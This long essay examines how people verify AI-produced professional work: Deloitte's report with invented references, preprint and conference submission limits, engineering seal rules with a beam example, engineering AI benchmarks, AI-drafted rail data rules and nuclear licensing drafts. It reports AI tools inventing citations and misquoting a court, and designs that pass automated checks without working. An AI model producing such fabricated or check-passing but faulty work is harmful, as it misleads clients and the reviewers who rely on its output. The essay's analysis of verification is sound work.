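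Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the problems and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). On August 22, a journalist sent a list of problems to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), which later released the enquiry among other letters. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, citing one of them on five different pages, but she had confirmed that neither existed. It also cited an article by Terry Carney under a wrong title. Deloitte had used the article to support principles of software design, but according to the enquiry, Carney argues in it against placing excessive conditions on welfare.

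The report also misdescribed a Federal Court case and quoted words that the judge never said. Rudge told Newsday that this was "about misstating the law to the Australian government". He considered it worse than the false references, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

After assessing the case for doing so, the employment department had let Deloitte use specific AI tools to analyse computer code. But Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise the court case and to complete and format citations. In early September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that these uses had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never mentioned AI as the cause.

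On September 26, after an internal review under its chief risk officer, Deloitte delivered a corrected report. It fixed the footnotes and reference list, rewrote the summary of the court case, and added a note about the AI use that the department had agreed to. Deloitte said none of this affected its findings or recommendations. The department had asked for the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 percent of the A$440,000 price. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund, although one senator thought it should return the full amount. In its apology of October 14, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

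Deloitte's assurance about its findings may be true, but if the firm could replace so many sources without changing a single conclusion, those sources can't have supported the conclusions much. Rudge could find the false references because he knew the field and the report was public, but he couldn't check the analysis of the department's computer code in the same way. The department had paid for advice on that system, and the corrected footnotes are no evidence of whether the advice was right.

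### Limits on submissions

Some organisations that handle research papers have responded by limiting how many each person can submit. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, introduced a limit of two submissions per person per calendar month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), the official announcement, describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Volunteer moderators had always restrained the few people who submitted far more papers than anyone could plausibly write, but AI has made it unclear how many that is. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

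In October, the first month of the limit, submissions reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4 percent more than in September. Doubling in two years means growing about 3 percent a month, so the limit had no visible effect on the trend. One month is too short to be sure, and submissions might have grown faster without the limit. But even at two papers each, the October total would require only about 21,000 submitters. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting.

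STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted stricter rules for 2027. Its *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. Each author can appear on at most five submissions. Authors can't be anonymous and must disclose any substantial use of AI. The organisers post every paper publicly, partly so that reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality.

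STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require each paper to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the work. The video should show the author's own understanding and must not correct an error in the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. This time it expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules, and the public list shows 1,665. The number might have been higher without the limit, but reviewers still have about twice as much to read as before. Authors won't hear the decisions until February 2027, so nobody can yet say whether the videos help.

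The two sets of rules also interact, because STOC required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before its own deadline of November 2. This may explain part of arXiv's October record, which was 1,789 papers above the September figure. An author with five STOC papers would have had to start submitting them to arXiv months ahead or ask co-authors to submit some.

### Rationing papers and finding errors

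The obvious objection to these limits is that they count papers without checking them. A productive laboratory has to hold back its third sound study of the month, even though a fraudster can post two invented ones. Avasthi (2026) complains that, under the arXiv policy, volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a mistaken rejection can use up half of an author's monthly allowance.

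The objection is correct, but errors are also harder to find when reviewers have too much to read. If the same reviewers receive 1,665 papers instead of 800, each paper gets less than half as much of their time. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues also tended to do better on the tasks where they spent longer. An effective limit could prevent review from getting worse but couldn't make it good, because the medical referees found only a quarter to a third of the planted errors even before any flood of AI-written papers.

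Recording a video for STOC takes time, which discourages people from submitting papers they haven't read. Explaining a proof may also help an author find a gap in it. But a fluent talk about the main ideas could easily leave out a wrong sign like the one that led to the withdrawal of three OpenAI mathematics papers. Watching every video once would take at least 555 hours, so reviewers will probably watch only some.

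arXiv has another rule that does target errors. Authors can lose the right to submit for a year if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers, as CERN Courier (2026) reported in July. This punishes carelessness regardless of how many papers someone writes. One expert quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that arXiv's staff could apply it on a large scale. Rigorous human checking is already creating bottlenecks at journals, according to *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an editorial in Science.

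Software can do the simplest part of that checking. Topaz and colleagues' system verified tens of millions of references, and Practical Neurology reports that they want journals to run such checks when authors submit a paper. A similar check would probably have flagged the two nonexistent books attributed to Burton Crawford before the Australian government published Deloitte's report. It would also have flagged the wrong title on Carney's article, but once Deloitte corrected the title, only someone who read the article could have noticed that it didn't support the argument.

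## Engineering calculations under a licensed engineer's seal

A named person usually has to answer for the design of a bridge or public building, whereas Deloitte answered for its report as a firm. In the United States and Canada, state and provincial boards license engineers, and a licensed engineer takes responsibility for a design by signing the drawings and calculations and stamping them with a personal seal.

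The seal means that the engineer was in responsible charge of the work, even if others did some of it. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American association, defines the term in an ethics case, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The engineer must be "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion", and must make the engineering decisions personally or direct and control the people who make them. Someone who only reviews drawings after others have prepared them is not in responsible charge.

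The standard for sealing engineering work is stricter than the one programmers or scientists apply. A maintainer who merges a pull request or a referee who recommends a paper normally sees the work only after the author has finished it. The engineering profession considers that insufficient, even when the author is competent.

### What the rules require when AI does part of the work

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* on July 16, 2025. The guidelines require an engineer who uses AI to control the work directly, oversee all the data that goes into the model, and be able to reproduce the output without AI. Engineers may give the model only data that a licensed person has verified. They must keep records of the inputs, outputs and validation, and shouldn't use AI for work they aren't already competent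 to do.

The board asks engineers to be able to reproduce the output, but not to reproduce it every time. That is a sensible test of competence, but an engineer who can redo a calculation and doesn't may still miss an error in it. The board also tells engineers to "regularly review and validate AI outputs", but doesn't explain how.

Engineers and Geoscientists BC, the provincial regulator, recommends in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) that engineers test design software against a hand calculation or a problem with a known answer, such as a textbook exercise, and log who did the test and when. Ontario's regulator has also adopted the document. For AI tools, engineers may also need to record the version, run a range of test cases, and validate the output at each use if the tool changes over time. If a risk assessment finds the work to be high-risk, a separate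 professional must review it independently.

In the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) case, an environmental engineer used AI to draft a report and to generate plans for groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations. NSPE's ethics board decided that using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge before sealing them. The board compared proper use of AI to directing an intern, where the engineer sets the constraints in advance, challenges the proposals and accepts a design only after understanding it. The client happened to know enough to notice the omissions, but many clients would not.

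These rules are much clearer about who is responsible than about how to check calculations. This is partly unavoidable, because a board that regulates everything from bridges to land surveys can't list the right check for every one. The threat of losing a licence encourages engineers to be careful, but they can still check the wrong thing.

### A beam without its safety factors

Suppose a beam spans 8 metres between two simple supports. It carries a permanent load of 6 kilonewtons per metre (kN/m), mostly the weight of the floor, and a variable load of 8 kN/m from people and furniture. The designer needs the bending moment, which measures how strongly the loads bend the beam, to choose a beam that can resist it.

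The moment is greatest in the middle. If the total load is w per metre and the span is L, each support pushes up with half the load, wL/2, at a distance of L/2 from the middle. The load on that half of the beam pushes down with the same force, at an average distance of L/4. The moment is therefore

M = (wL/2)(L/2) − (wL/2)(L/4) = wL²/8.

An AI model adds the two loads to get 14 kN/m and calculates 14 × 8²/8 = 112 kNm. The arithmetic is right, but the model has left out the safety factors. European design rules multiply the permanent load by 1.35 and the variable load by 1.5, to allow for loads heavier than expected. The design load is then 1.35 × 6 + 1.5 × 8 = 20.1 kN/m and the moment is 160.8 kNm, so the AI's figure is 30 percent too low.

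| Step | Reviewer who repeats the arithmetic | Reviewer who starts again from the loads |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent load | accepts 6 kN/m | 1.35 × 6 = 8.1 kN/m |
| Variable load | accepts 8 kN/m | 1.5 × 8 = 12 kN/m |
| Total | 6 + 8 = 14 kN/m | 8.1 + 12 = 20.1 kN/m |
| Bending moment | 14 × 8²/8 = 112 kNm | 20.1 × 8²/8 = **160.8 kNm** |
| Conclusion | the AI is right | the AI's moment is 30% too low |

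The first reviewer would still get 112 kNm after entering 14 kN/m into a different calculator or a structural analysis program. The check would be independent of the AI's arithmetic but not of its assumption about the load. A reviewer may also not notice that 14 kN/m is in the wrong calculation, because the figure looks familiar. Engineers correctly use loads without safety factors when they work out how far a beam will sag in ordinary use.

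The mistake might not show in the finished building either. A beam designed to resist exactly 112 kNm would carry the expected loads, and people could use the floor for years. But any variable load above the expected 8 kN/m would take the beam past its design resistance. A correctly designed beam could carry a variable load of 14.1 kN/m, 76 percent more than expected, before reaching that limit.

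Recalculating one beam from its loads takes a minute, but a large building may have thousands of structural members. A reviewer can check many of them quickly by dividing each design load by the sum of the unfactored loads. For beams like this one, the ratio must lie between 1.35 and 1.5. The correct ratio here is 20.1/14, or about 1.44, but the AI's is 1. This test would catch the missing load factors without repeating any of the AI's steps.

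Neither reviewer has asked whether 8 kN/m is the right variable load. If the client plans to fill the room with shelves of archived paper, the real load could be much higher, and a beam designed with all the correct factors would still be unsafe. Checking the assumed load against the client's plans is validation, and it requires talking to the client.

### The errors AI makes in design

Arithmetic seems to be a minor source of error in AI-made designs. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 design tasks in nine fields, including structures, robotics and electronic circuits. Simulations and other test programs checked whether each design met its requirements. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34 percent of the tasks on average.

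The researchers then manually classified the errors in three models' failed designs. Missing engineering knowledge and broken constraints, such as exceeding a structural limit, together made up 55 to 67 percent of the errors. Most of the rest came from inventing information, such as equations or parameters, or from applying a memorised solution that didn't suit the task. Pure computation errors made up only 6 to 9 percent. A failed design could have several kinds of error, so these percentages are shares of errors, not designs.

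Leaving out the safety factors would count as missing knowledge, or as a broken constraint if the task had specified them. A reviewer who only repeats the arithmetic is therefore checking for one of the rarer kinds of error.

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models*, a British guide that includes material from June 2025, recommends asking a language model for the procedure and having a person do the calculation, because models make arithmetic mistakes. Guo and colleagues' results suggest, though, that the procedure needs at least as much scrutiny as the arithmetic. The guide does tell engineers to look up the model's equations in the design code, which would expose an invented formula. But the beam formula is correct, so an engineer who looked it up might still not notice that an earlier step was missing.

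The models tested in EngDesign are now old, and newer ones do much better on some engineering work. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) reports that leading models perform at a near-expert level on questions from nine engineering fields. Results are worse when a model has to produce a design or a complete analysis. On the 85 tasks in *Physical-Engineering's Last Exam* (PLE, 2026), the best average score was 50.6 percent.

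In STRUCTURE magazine, Robert Dowell and Althaf Shajihan of San Diego State University describe giving GPT-5 drawings of five structures whose internal forces depend on the stiffness of their parts. The model read the drawings correctly, chose standard methods and wrote its own programs to carry them out. But its answers were often wrong, sometimes by a wide margin, and it could fail on a problem it had solved in another attempt. When its answer differed from the hand calculation, the engineers used another hand method as an independent check on their own work.

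The inconsistency also weakens the Canadian advice to validate a tool on known problems. Conventional software that solves a textbook beam problem correctly once will do so again, but a language model may not. Test cases can show how often a model is right, but the engineer still has to check each answer that goes into the design.

Some of AI's mistakes are easier to notice than others. When GPT-5.2 wrote scripts for two commercial analysis programs, it failed on every benchmark problem, according to *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026). One common mistake was using the wrong name for a table of loads, which probably stops the program or produces an obvious fault. In other scripts, GPT-5.2 connected parts of the frame wrongly or left out joints. Those mistakes are more dangerous if the program still runs, because it may then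 accurately analyze the wrong structure.

The most recent evidence from civil engineering is *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI models on construction drawings of real bridges and tunnels. GPT-6 Astra answered more than 93 percent of questions about the drawings correctly. In 19 design tasks, models had to adapt a drawing to new dimensions, for example by widening a slab. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol removed more than 80 percent of the values that had to change, but wrote only 48 and 49 percent of the new values correctly. Both models would have received a higher overall page score if they had submitted the old drawing unchanged.

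In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to redraw the reinforcement for the top of a bridge support. The top should have been wider and skewed, but the model kept it rectangular. It calculated a length of 7,902 mm for one set of steel bars instead of 8,712 mm, left another set unchanged and got all the totals wrong. A reviewer who added up the bars in the model's table could have found the totals consistent with the wrong lengths, and would have had to check the shape of the support to find the cause. Zheng and colleagues compared the drawings with the designers' originals but did not test whether the structures were strong enough.

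A design can also pass many automatic checks and still not do its job. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on designing optical components and circuits. All 16 of GPT-6 Astra's open-ended designs passed the checks, such as those on layout, connections and operating limits, but only two met their performance targets. Optical chips are very different from beams, and some of the targets may be hard for people to reach too, but the result is a reason not to treat passed checks as evidence that a design works.

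### Three layers of automatic checks

Better automatic checks might catch more of these errors before an engineer sees the design. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks AI-made designs of beams, trusses and frames in three layers. A language model turns a written request into dimensions, materials and loads. Conventional software then calculates the forces by finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces and solves the equations for all of them together.

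The first layer tests the calculation software on ten standard problems. For simple beams, its answers must be within 1 percent of the textbook solution. For most of the other structures, the software's answers must be within 2 or 3 percent of an answer from ANSYS, a separate commercial program.

The second layer checks the model of the structure before the analysis. The system confirms that the structure has joints, at least one support and a correctly applied load. It then shows the user a preview of the dimensions, supports and loads, and waits for confirmation. This is meant to catch misreadings, such as confusing the length of one span with the total length.

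The third layer compares the results with limits from design codes. For instance, a simply supported beam may sag by no more than its span divided by 250, which is 32 mm for an 8-metre beam. If a design breaks a limit, the system prompts the language model to repair it, specifying which limit was broken and by how much, and can repeat this up to ten times. Once a design passes, the model may also propose alternatives that score better on safety, economy and other measures.

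The researchers tested the system on 44 cases. Without the repair loop, 56.8 percent of the designs complied with the limits, whether a single prompt or a team of AI agents produced them. With the loop, 98.6 percent complied, and the designs used about 6 percent less material. The system marked the roughly six failures in 440 runs as non-compliant and left them for an engineer to resolve, which is much safer than returning a plausible design every time.

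In the tests, 98.6 percent of the designs passed the code checker, but this doesn't show that they were sound. The same checker had told the model what to repair, so the repair loop could not correct a fault that the checker doesn't look for. The researchers have not yet compared the system's designs with registered engineers' judgments in a blind test, and they tested only flat structures that deform in proportion to the load. The paper is also inconsistent about how many designs complied before repair. It lists eight of the twelve simply supported beams as initially non-compliant but reports that all twelve passed without the loop.

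A more basic gap is that these checks can miss a wrong load. Suppose that, in the beam example, the language model gives the analysis software a wrong design load of 14 kN/m. The software passes the first layer because it correctly calculates 112 kNm from that load. The structure passes the automatic part of the second layer because it has joints, supports and a load. In the third layer, the checker compares stresses calculated from the wrong load with the correct limits, so a beam that is too weak can pass.

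The user might notice the load in the preview, but the tests didn't measure how often, because the researchers replaced the user's confirmations with scripted default responses to make the runs repeatable. They separately tested 33 difficult requests, including ambiguous and contradictory ones. The system failed three at first but handled all 33 after fixes. However, they report no test in which the model misread a load or left out its safety factors.

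The system is still useful for sizing a beam once an engineer has settled the loads and the layout. Luo, Lin and colleagues call it an assistant and leave the final judgment to a qualified engineer. The system takes about two minutes per design, excluding the time people spend responding, so the engineer can do little to direct it while it runs. To remain in responsible charge, the engineer would have to make the important decisions beforehand, including which loads and safety factors apply, and then confirm that the system used them.

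### Checking AI like a junior engineer

Engineering firms generally think their existing review practices can handle AI-made work. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), from the research arm of an association of American engineering companies, draws on interviews with 21 people from engineering firms, clients, insurers, licensing authorities and technology companies. Several saw AI as no different from any other engineering tool. One public infrastructure owner said, "I care whether the answer is right." Legal and insurance professionals said firms become liable when engineers rely on AI's mistakes without appropriate review.

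The British guide says that a checking engineer should treat a language model's work as they would a graduate engineer's. This approach has several advantages. Firms have always employed inexperienced people who forget safety factors, and experienced checkers know to look for such mistakes. The approach also doesn't require a theory of how AI fails, and it keeps a person responsible for every calculation.

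But the comparison with a graduate has limits. A graduate who isn't sure which factors apply can ask, while the Institution of Structural Engineers' guide warns that language models are overconfident and unlikely to ask for help. A supervisor also learns where a particular graduate tends to go wrong, which is harder with a model that solves a problem on one attempt and fails on the next.

Checking also gets harder as AI improves. Dan Reynolds, who leads AI work at the engineering firm Walter P Moore, told the American Society of Civil Engineers that a model that was right 98 percent of the time would only make the remaining 2 percent harder to find. The ACEC Research Institute likewise expects engineers to face fewer obvious errors and more subtle ones.

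Suppose a building has 500 beams and the AI gets 2 percent of them wrong, so ten are faulty. A checker who picks 20 beams at random and recalculates them perfectly will find no fault about two times in three. If the AI got 30 percent wrong, the same checker would almost certainly find a faulty beam and start checking the rest. The building with ten faulty beams has far fewer mistakes, but they are more likely to go unnoticed. Sampling works much better when the AI makes the same mistake on every beam, such as omitting the safety factors, because the checker would find it in any beam sampled.

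The Institution of Structural Engineers says that language models can't currently serve as independent checkers and that a qualified person must check the work. For British road structures that need the more independent categories of check, it says the designer must record which model they used. The checker should then avoid any tool based on the same underlying model, because it may miss the same errors. This precaution is sensible but may not catch a wrong input, since a different model given a load of 14 kN/m will probably also get 112 kNm. North American engineers may not know that a design needs this precaution, because neither NSPE nor Engineers and Geoscientists BC imposes a general duty to disclose AI use.

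The reply that firms already know how to check juniors' work also depends on a continuing supply of experienced checkers. Engineers have traditionally developed judgment by doing routine calculations and checking drawings, tasks that AI can increasingly take over. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) warns that someone who has never checked a retaining wall by hand will struggle to spot a subtle error in an AI's design. It suggests having graduates do manual checks before they see the AI's answer. For the 8-metre beam, a graduate would have to work out the design load without seeing the figure of 14 kN/m. This would give the graduate practice and the firm a calculation that doesn't depend on the AI's assumptions.

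## Rail signalling data and nuclear licensing documents

A structural engineer's seal records who is responsible for a design, but not how it was checked. Rail signalling and nuclear power also require evidence of the checks. A signalling supplier must show an assessor how it tested its work, and a reactor company must show a government agency why its plant is safe. Both industries have started using language models to prepare this material, rail in one research project and nuclear power much more widely.

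### One rule about balises

The European Train Control System (ETCS) automatically brakes a train that goes too fast. It depends on data about each line, including speed limits, gradients and the positions of balises, track devices that send messages to passing trains. An error in this data can be as dangerous as an error in the code. In December 2019, a French high-speed train running under ETCS took a turnout at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h. The accident investigators recommended using tests and formal proof to assess how companies validate such data.

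In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (July 2026), Lecomte and Germain of the French company CLEARSY proposed letting a language model write the validation rules. Anthropic's Claude drafts each rule in the mathematical language of B, a notation for logic, sets and arithmetic. A program called a solver then tests the track data against the rule. CLEARSY makes the solver, so it has a commercial interest in the approach.

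The European specifications require a minimum distance between balises in the same group, which CLEARSY sets at 5 metres. Claude's rule requires any two balises in the same group and on the same section of track to be at least 5 metres apart. The solver multiplies distances by 100, so the rule has to give this distance as 500.

The solver compares every such pair, which takes about seven seconds. It reports OK if all the pairs pass, KO with the failing pair if any fails, and NONE if the data contain nothing to compare.

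Some early drafts of distance rules left out the scaling. As the table shows, a draft with 5 in place of 500 would require a gap of 5 centimetres instead of 5 metres.

| Two balises in one group | Real distance | Rule with 500 | Rule with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 40 m and 46 m on one section | 6 m | passes | passes |
| At 40 m and 43 m on one section | 3 m | **fails** | passes |
| At 99 m on a 100 m section and 1 m on the next | 2 m | not compared | not compared |

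In the second row, the solver would work perfectly and still pass bad data, just as Lean accepts a correct proof of a theorem that is too weak. A person has to compare the rule with the specification to notice the missing zeros.

The third pair is too close under either version, but its balises are on different sections, which the rule does not cover. Each section has its own zero point, so subtracting one position from the other would give a meaningless 98 metres. In some of its work, Claude confused positions on one section with positions on the whole network, and the software or a reviewer caught the mistake. CLEARSY has not yet written the rule that compares neighbouring sections.

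### A reviewer and a reason to reject

CLEARSY already required an engineer other than the author to review each rule. Lecomte and Germain extend this practice to Claude's work and list eight kinds of artifact for people to review. They specify the reviewer's role but not a particular person; for example, a "B reviewer" in their table is someone who can read the mathematical language.

| Artifact | Reviewer | Reference | One ground for rejection |
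|---|---|---|---|
| List matching clauses to rules | Signalling engineer, B reviewer | European specifications | A rule misinterprets its clause |
| Draft rule | B reviewer | The clause and a style guide | Too strict, too lax or in the wrong units |
| Definitions for reading the data | B reviewer | The data format | Mixes two ways of measuring position |
| Auxiliary calculations | B reviewer | The solver's documentation | A loop runs once too often |
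| Track database | Signalling engineer | CLEARSY's catalogue | Unknown origin |
| Converted track data | Engineer responsible for the converter | The original database | Doesn't match the original |
| Track scenario written by Claude | Signalling engineer | The railway simulator | The simulator won't load it |
| Failure reported by the solver | B reviewer, signalling engineer | The rule and its clause | The rule is wrong, not the data |

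A B reviewer would reject the rule containing 5 because the units are wrong. If the correct rule reported two balises 3 metres apart, a B reviewer and a signalling engineer would confirm that the data were wrong before anyone acted on the report. These instructions are far more specific than engineering boards' advice on checking AI's calculations.

However, the last row covers only failures. A rule that is too lax produces no failure to investigate, so the B reviewer who reads the draft may be the only person who could catch it. Lecomte and Germain can't yet say how often reviewers succeed, because the review was still under way when they wrote. They plan to publish the numbers of accepted, rejected and reworked artifacts later.

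They describe only one caught error in detail, and it is weak evidence that the process would catch a dangerous speed limit. Claude wrote a track scenario that looked well-formed, but the simulator rejected it because it lacked two digital fingerprints that a separate program calculates. The simulator would have rejected a safe scenario for the same reason.

### Tool qualification

An assessor also needs a reason to trust an OK result from the solver. Tool qualification provides evidence that a tool is trustworthy for a particular task. The European rail software standard EN 50128 classifies tools by the harm a fault in them could do. A fault in a class T2 tool can hide a defect in the software but can't introduce one. The CLEARSY Data Solver has a T2 certificate, so engineers may use it to verify software at the highest safety level.

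The certificate doesn't cover Claude's draft rules or the converter that prepares the track data. If the converter misplaces a decimal point and records a 3-metre gap as 30 metres, the certified solver will correctly report that 30 metres is enough, even though the actual gap is too short.

Claude also helped write the converter, so it could misunderstand a database field in the same way in both the converter and a rule. The project's 324 automatic tests check whether its software can read a file and write it back correctly, but the software could pass them while misinterpreting the field. Having different people review the rules and the converted data is better protection.

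Qualifying Claude would be very hard, since its answers vary and its supplier can change the model. Lecomte and Germain avoid this problem by letting Claude propose rules but not approve them. The design is sensible, but it relies more on the reviewers and any existing rules.

CLEARSY has built the converter and 82 rules. It ran 42 of the rules on a practice dataset with planted faults. The run took about five minutes and gave 28 OKs, seven KOs and seven NONEs. Each KO matched a planted fault, but Lecomte and Germain don't say whether any planted faults were missed. The minimum-distance rule was not among the seven that returned KO, so the test doesn't show that it can find balises placed too close together. Three other rules returned OK on a more realistic line, which had only six balises.

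Only 22 of the 82 rules come directly from the European specifications. Lecomte and Germain counted 147 rules in the four parts they studied, so they have covered 15 percent. They could write 21 more for the same track data. The other 104 can't be checked with these data because they concern things like the exact coding of a balise's message or how the train reacts to it.

The rest is a proposal in which a signalling engineer would ask in ordinary language which balises are too close, Claude would suggest a correction, and the solver would test it before it entered the database. CLEARSY has used Claude only with demonstration data, and using customers' data would require a model running on private computers. Lecomte and Germain expect such models to be weaker, which would probably mean more mistakes for reviewers to find.

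### Where nuclear companies use AI

A reactor company's safety case can't be reduced to a list of rules for a solver. To get a licence in the United States, the company has to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect the public. Its application explains what could go wrong and how the design prevents or limits the harm. NRC staff send questions, study the answers and write their own safety evaluation. Companies also need approval for many later changes, such as raising a reactor's power.

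So far, nuclear plants mostly seem to use AI to find documents. Atomic Canyon, a Californian company, launched its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant in August 2026 after a six-month pilot. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* names Constellation, which operates 21 reactors, as an early user. Vendors have offered AI this year to nearly all of the 94 US reactors, and most have accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). A search tool may miss the right record, but an engineer can read the records it finds.

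Drafting carries more risk because the AI also interprets the documents. In March 2026, the Department of Energy announced that Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, had drafted a 208-page chapter of a licence application. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) explains that Gordian worked from safety analyses that experts had already written, and cited its sources. An expert reviewer considered the result typical of a first draft, but Gordian sometimes confused safety limits with operating ranges.

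Suppose a reactor's coolant normally stays below 700 °C and must never exceed 800 °C. A draft could mistakenly give 800 °C as the top of the normal range and still cite the right page. A reviewer who only checks that the number appears in the source would approve it, even though a plant operating at that temperature would have no safety margin.

Other organisations are working on drafting. The Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (2025) covers requests to amend existing reactors' licences. The reactor maker Westinghouse advertises a model for "AI-powered licensing support", and Microsoft has promoted OpenAI's models for similar work, as the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes.

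None of this is engineering analysis. Gordian wrote about existing calculations and didn't work out how hot the fuel would get. AI has some uses in analysis, though. Blue Wave AI Labs presented tools for managing reactor cores at a 2024 NRC workshop. Oak Ridge National Laboratory plans to test the safety of designs with detailed computer simulations and to automate parts of the application review with Atomic Canyon's AI. Looking up a source can't reveal a mistake in a new calculation, so somebody has to repeat the calculation by another method.

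### What the NRC requires

In January 2026, the NRC's *How We Are Using AI* listed two tools in use at the agency, Microsoft's Copilot and an internal chatbot called SimplifAI. The chatbot runs on an OpenAI model and uses NRC documents to answer questions, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Most of the agency's other AI projects were still pilots in March.

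NRC slides describe versions of SimplifAI for technical reviewers, with selected documents and ready-made prompts. Reviewing a power increase involves about 120 technical areas, so even a good search tool could save a lot of time. The agency also planned to test AI agents and to use AI in 2026 for acceptance reviews, which check whether an application is complete enough to examine.

The NRC doesn't allow AI to replace its staff's professional judgment or legal interpretation, but in late 2025 it was still developing rules of behaviour for staff who use generative AI. In September 2026, its chief AI officer said that AI should help reviewers find information faster without compromising the independence of their decisions (Wilkinson, 2026, *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*). That is a good aim, but it doesn't specify what reviewers should check.

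NRC (2025) states that its internal AI policy does not apply to applicants. Applicants must follow the ordinary licensing rules, which require their submissions to be complete and accurate in all material respects. People other than the original designers must also verify the design of safety equipment. These duties are the same whether an engineer or an AI wrote the text. Unlike CLEARSY's table, they don't require a separate reviewer, reference and ground for rejection for each AI-made artifact.

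An NRC official told Nextgov that existing regulations were fairly flexible for AI that helps to run a plant, but that it was harder to verify whether people could explain and interpret the system's behaviour (*Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025). According to NRC slides, without guidance, both applicants and evaluators struggle to judge whether a submission is complete. The agency recommends that applicants discuss AI with its staff before applying.

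### The time AI might save

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, so both the agency and applicants have a strong reason to work faster. The Department of Energy says that Gordian drafted its chapter in about a day, while a team would have taken four to six weeks. That comparison leaves out the time experts need to correct the draft, which matters a great deal because the department intends to move experts from writing to review.

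The chief data officer of the nuclear regulator, NRC, said in June 2026 that AI was already shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). But reviews were getting faster before the agency launched SimplifAI in August 2025. According to NRC figures, it reviewed the construction permit for the Hermes 1 test reactor in 18 months rather than the planned 21, and the permit for Hermes 2 in 10 months rather than 14. It issued both permits before the end of 2024. NRC's *Efficiency in Action* lists AI alongside better scheduling, closer monitoring of progress and less detailed review of less important topics, so it is hard to know how much AI contributed.

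The largest estimate comes from a proposal to have the applicant's and the regulator's AI agents communicate directly. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, projects that this would cut review time by 65 percent, from 18 months to about six, and labour by up to 77 percent. Dave then applies the savings to all federal regulatory paperwork and estimates that they would equal almost 1 percent of US GDP, a very large extrapolation from a projection for one industry.

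The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argued in November 2025 that companies promising faster and cheaper licensing through AI misunderstand what licensing is for. The documents matter because the people responsible for a plant's risks have to understand and control those risks, and writing the safety analysis is part of how they do so. A similar rule in structural engineering requires whoever seals a design to have directed the work.

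AI Now also expects language models to produce convincing text with subtle errors that reviewers will miss because of automation bias. Checking carefully enough to catch these errors could take longer than writing the documents without AI. AI Now cites NASA researchers who found no good evidence that language models can write the arguments in a safety case, and who warned that automation "might set the human up to fail". It has since called for a federal ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting, in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*.

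Some of AI Now's evidence is out of date. It relies on a test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, and on a study in which early-2025 tools slowed programmers down. Models have improved a lot since then, and tools such as Gordian work from source documents. But Gordian's confusion about safety limits is the kind of subtle error that AI Now predicted. AI Now's point about understanding would apply even if the drafts were perfect, because engineers who never work through the safety analysis may not know what to do when the plant behaves unexpectedly.

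A complete ban on AI seems too broad, since it would presumably cover document search. A reviewer who finds an old safety evaluation in a minute has more time to read it. The case against using AI to write the safety argument or decide which hazards matter is much stronger.

### When both sides use AI

The NRC's review is most valuable when its staff catch something the applicant missed, which is less likely if both use the same model. Microsoft's licensing proposal and SimplifAI both rely on OpenAI's models, and even models from different companies tend to share errors.

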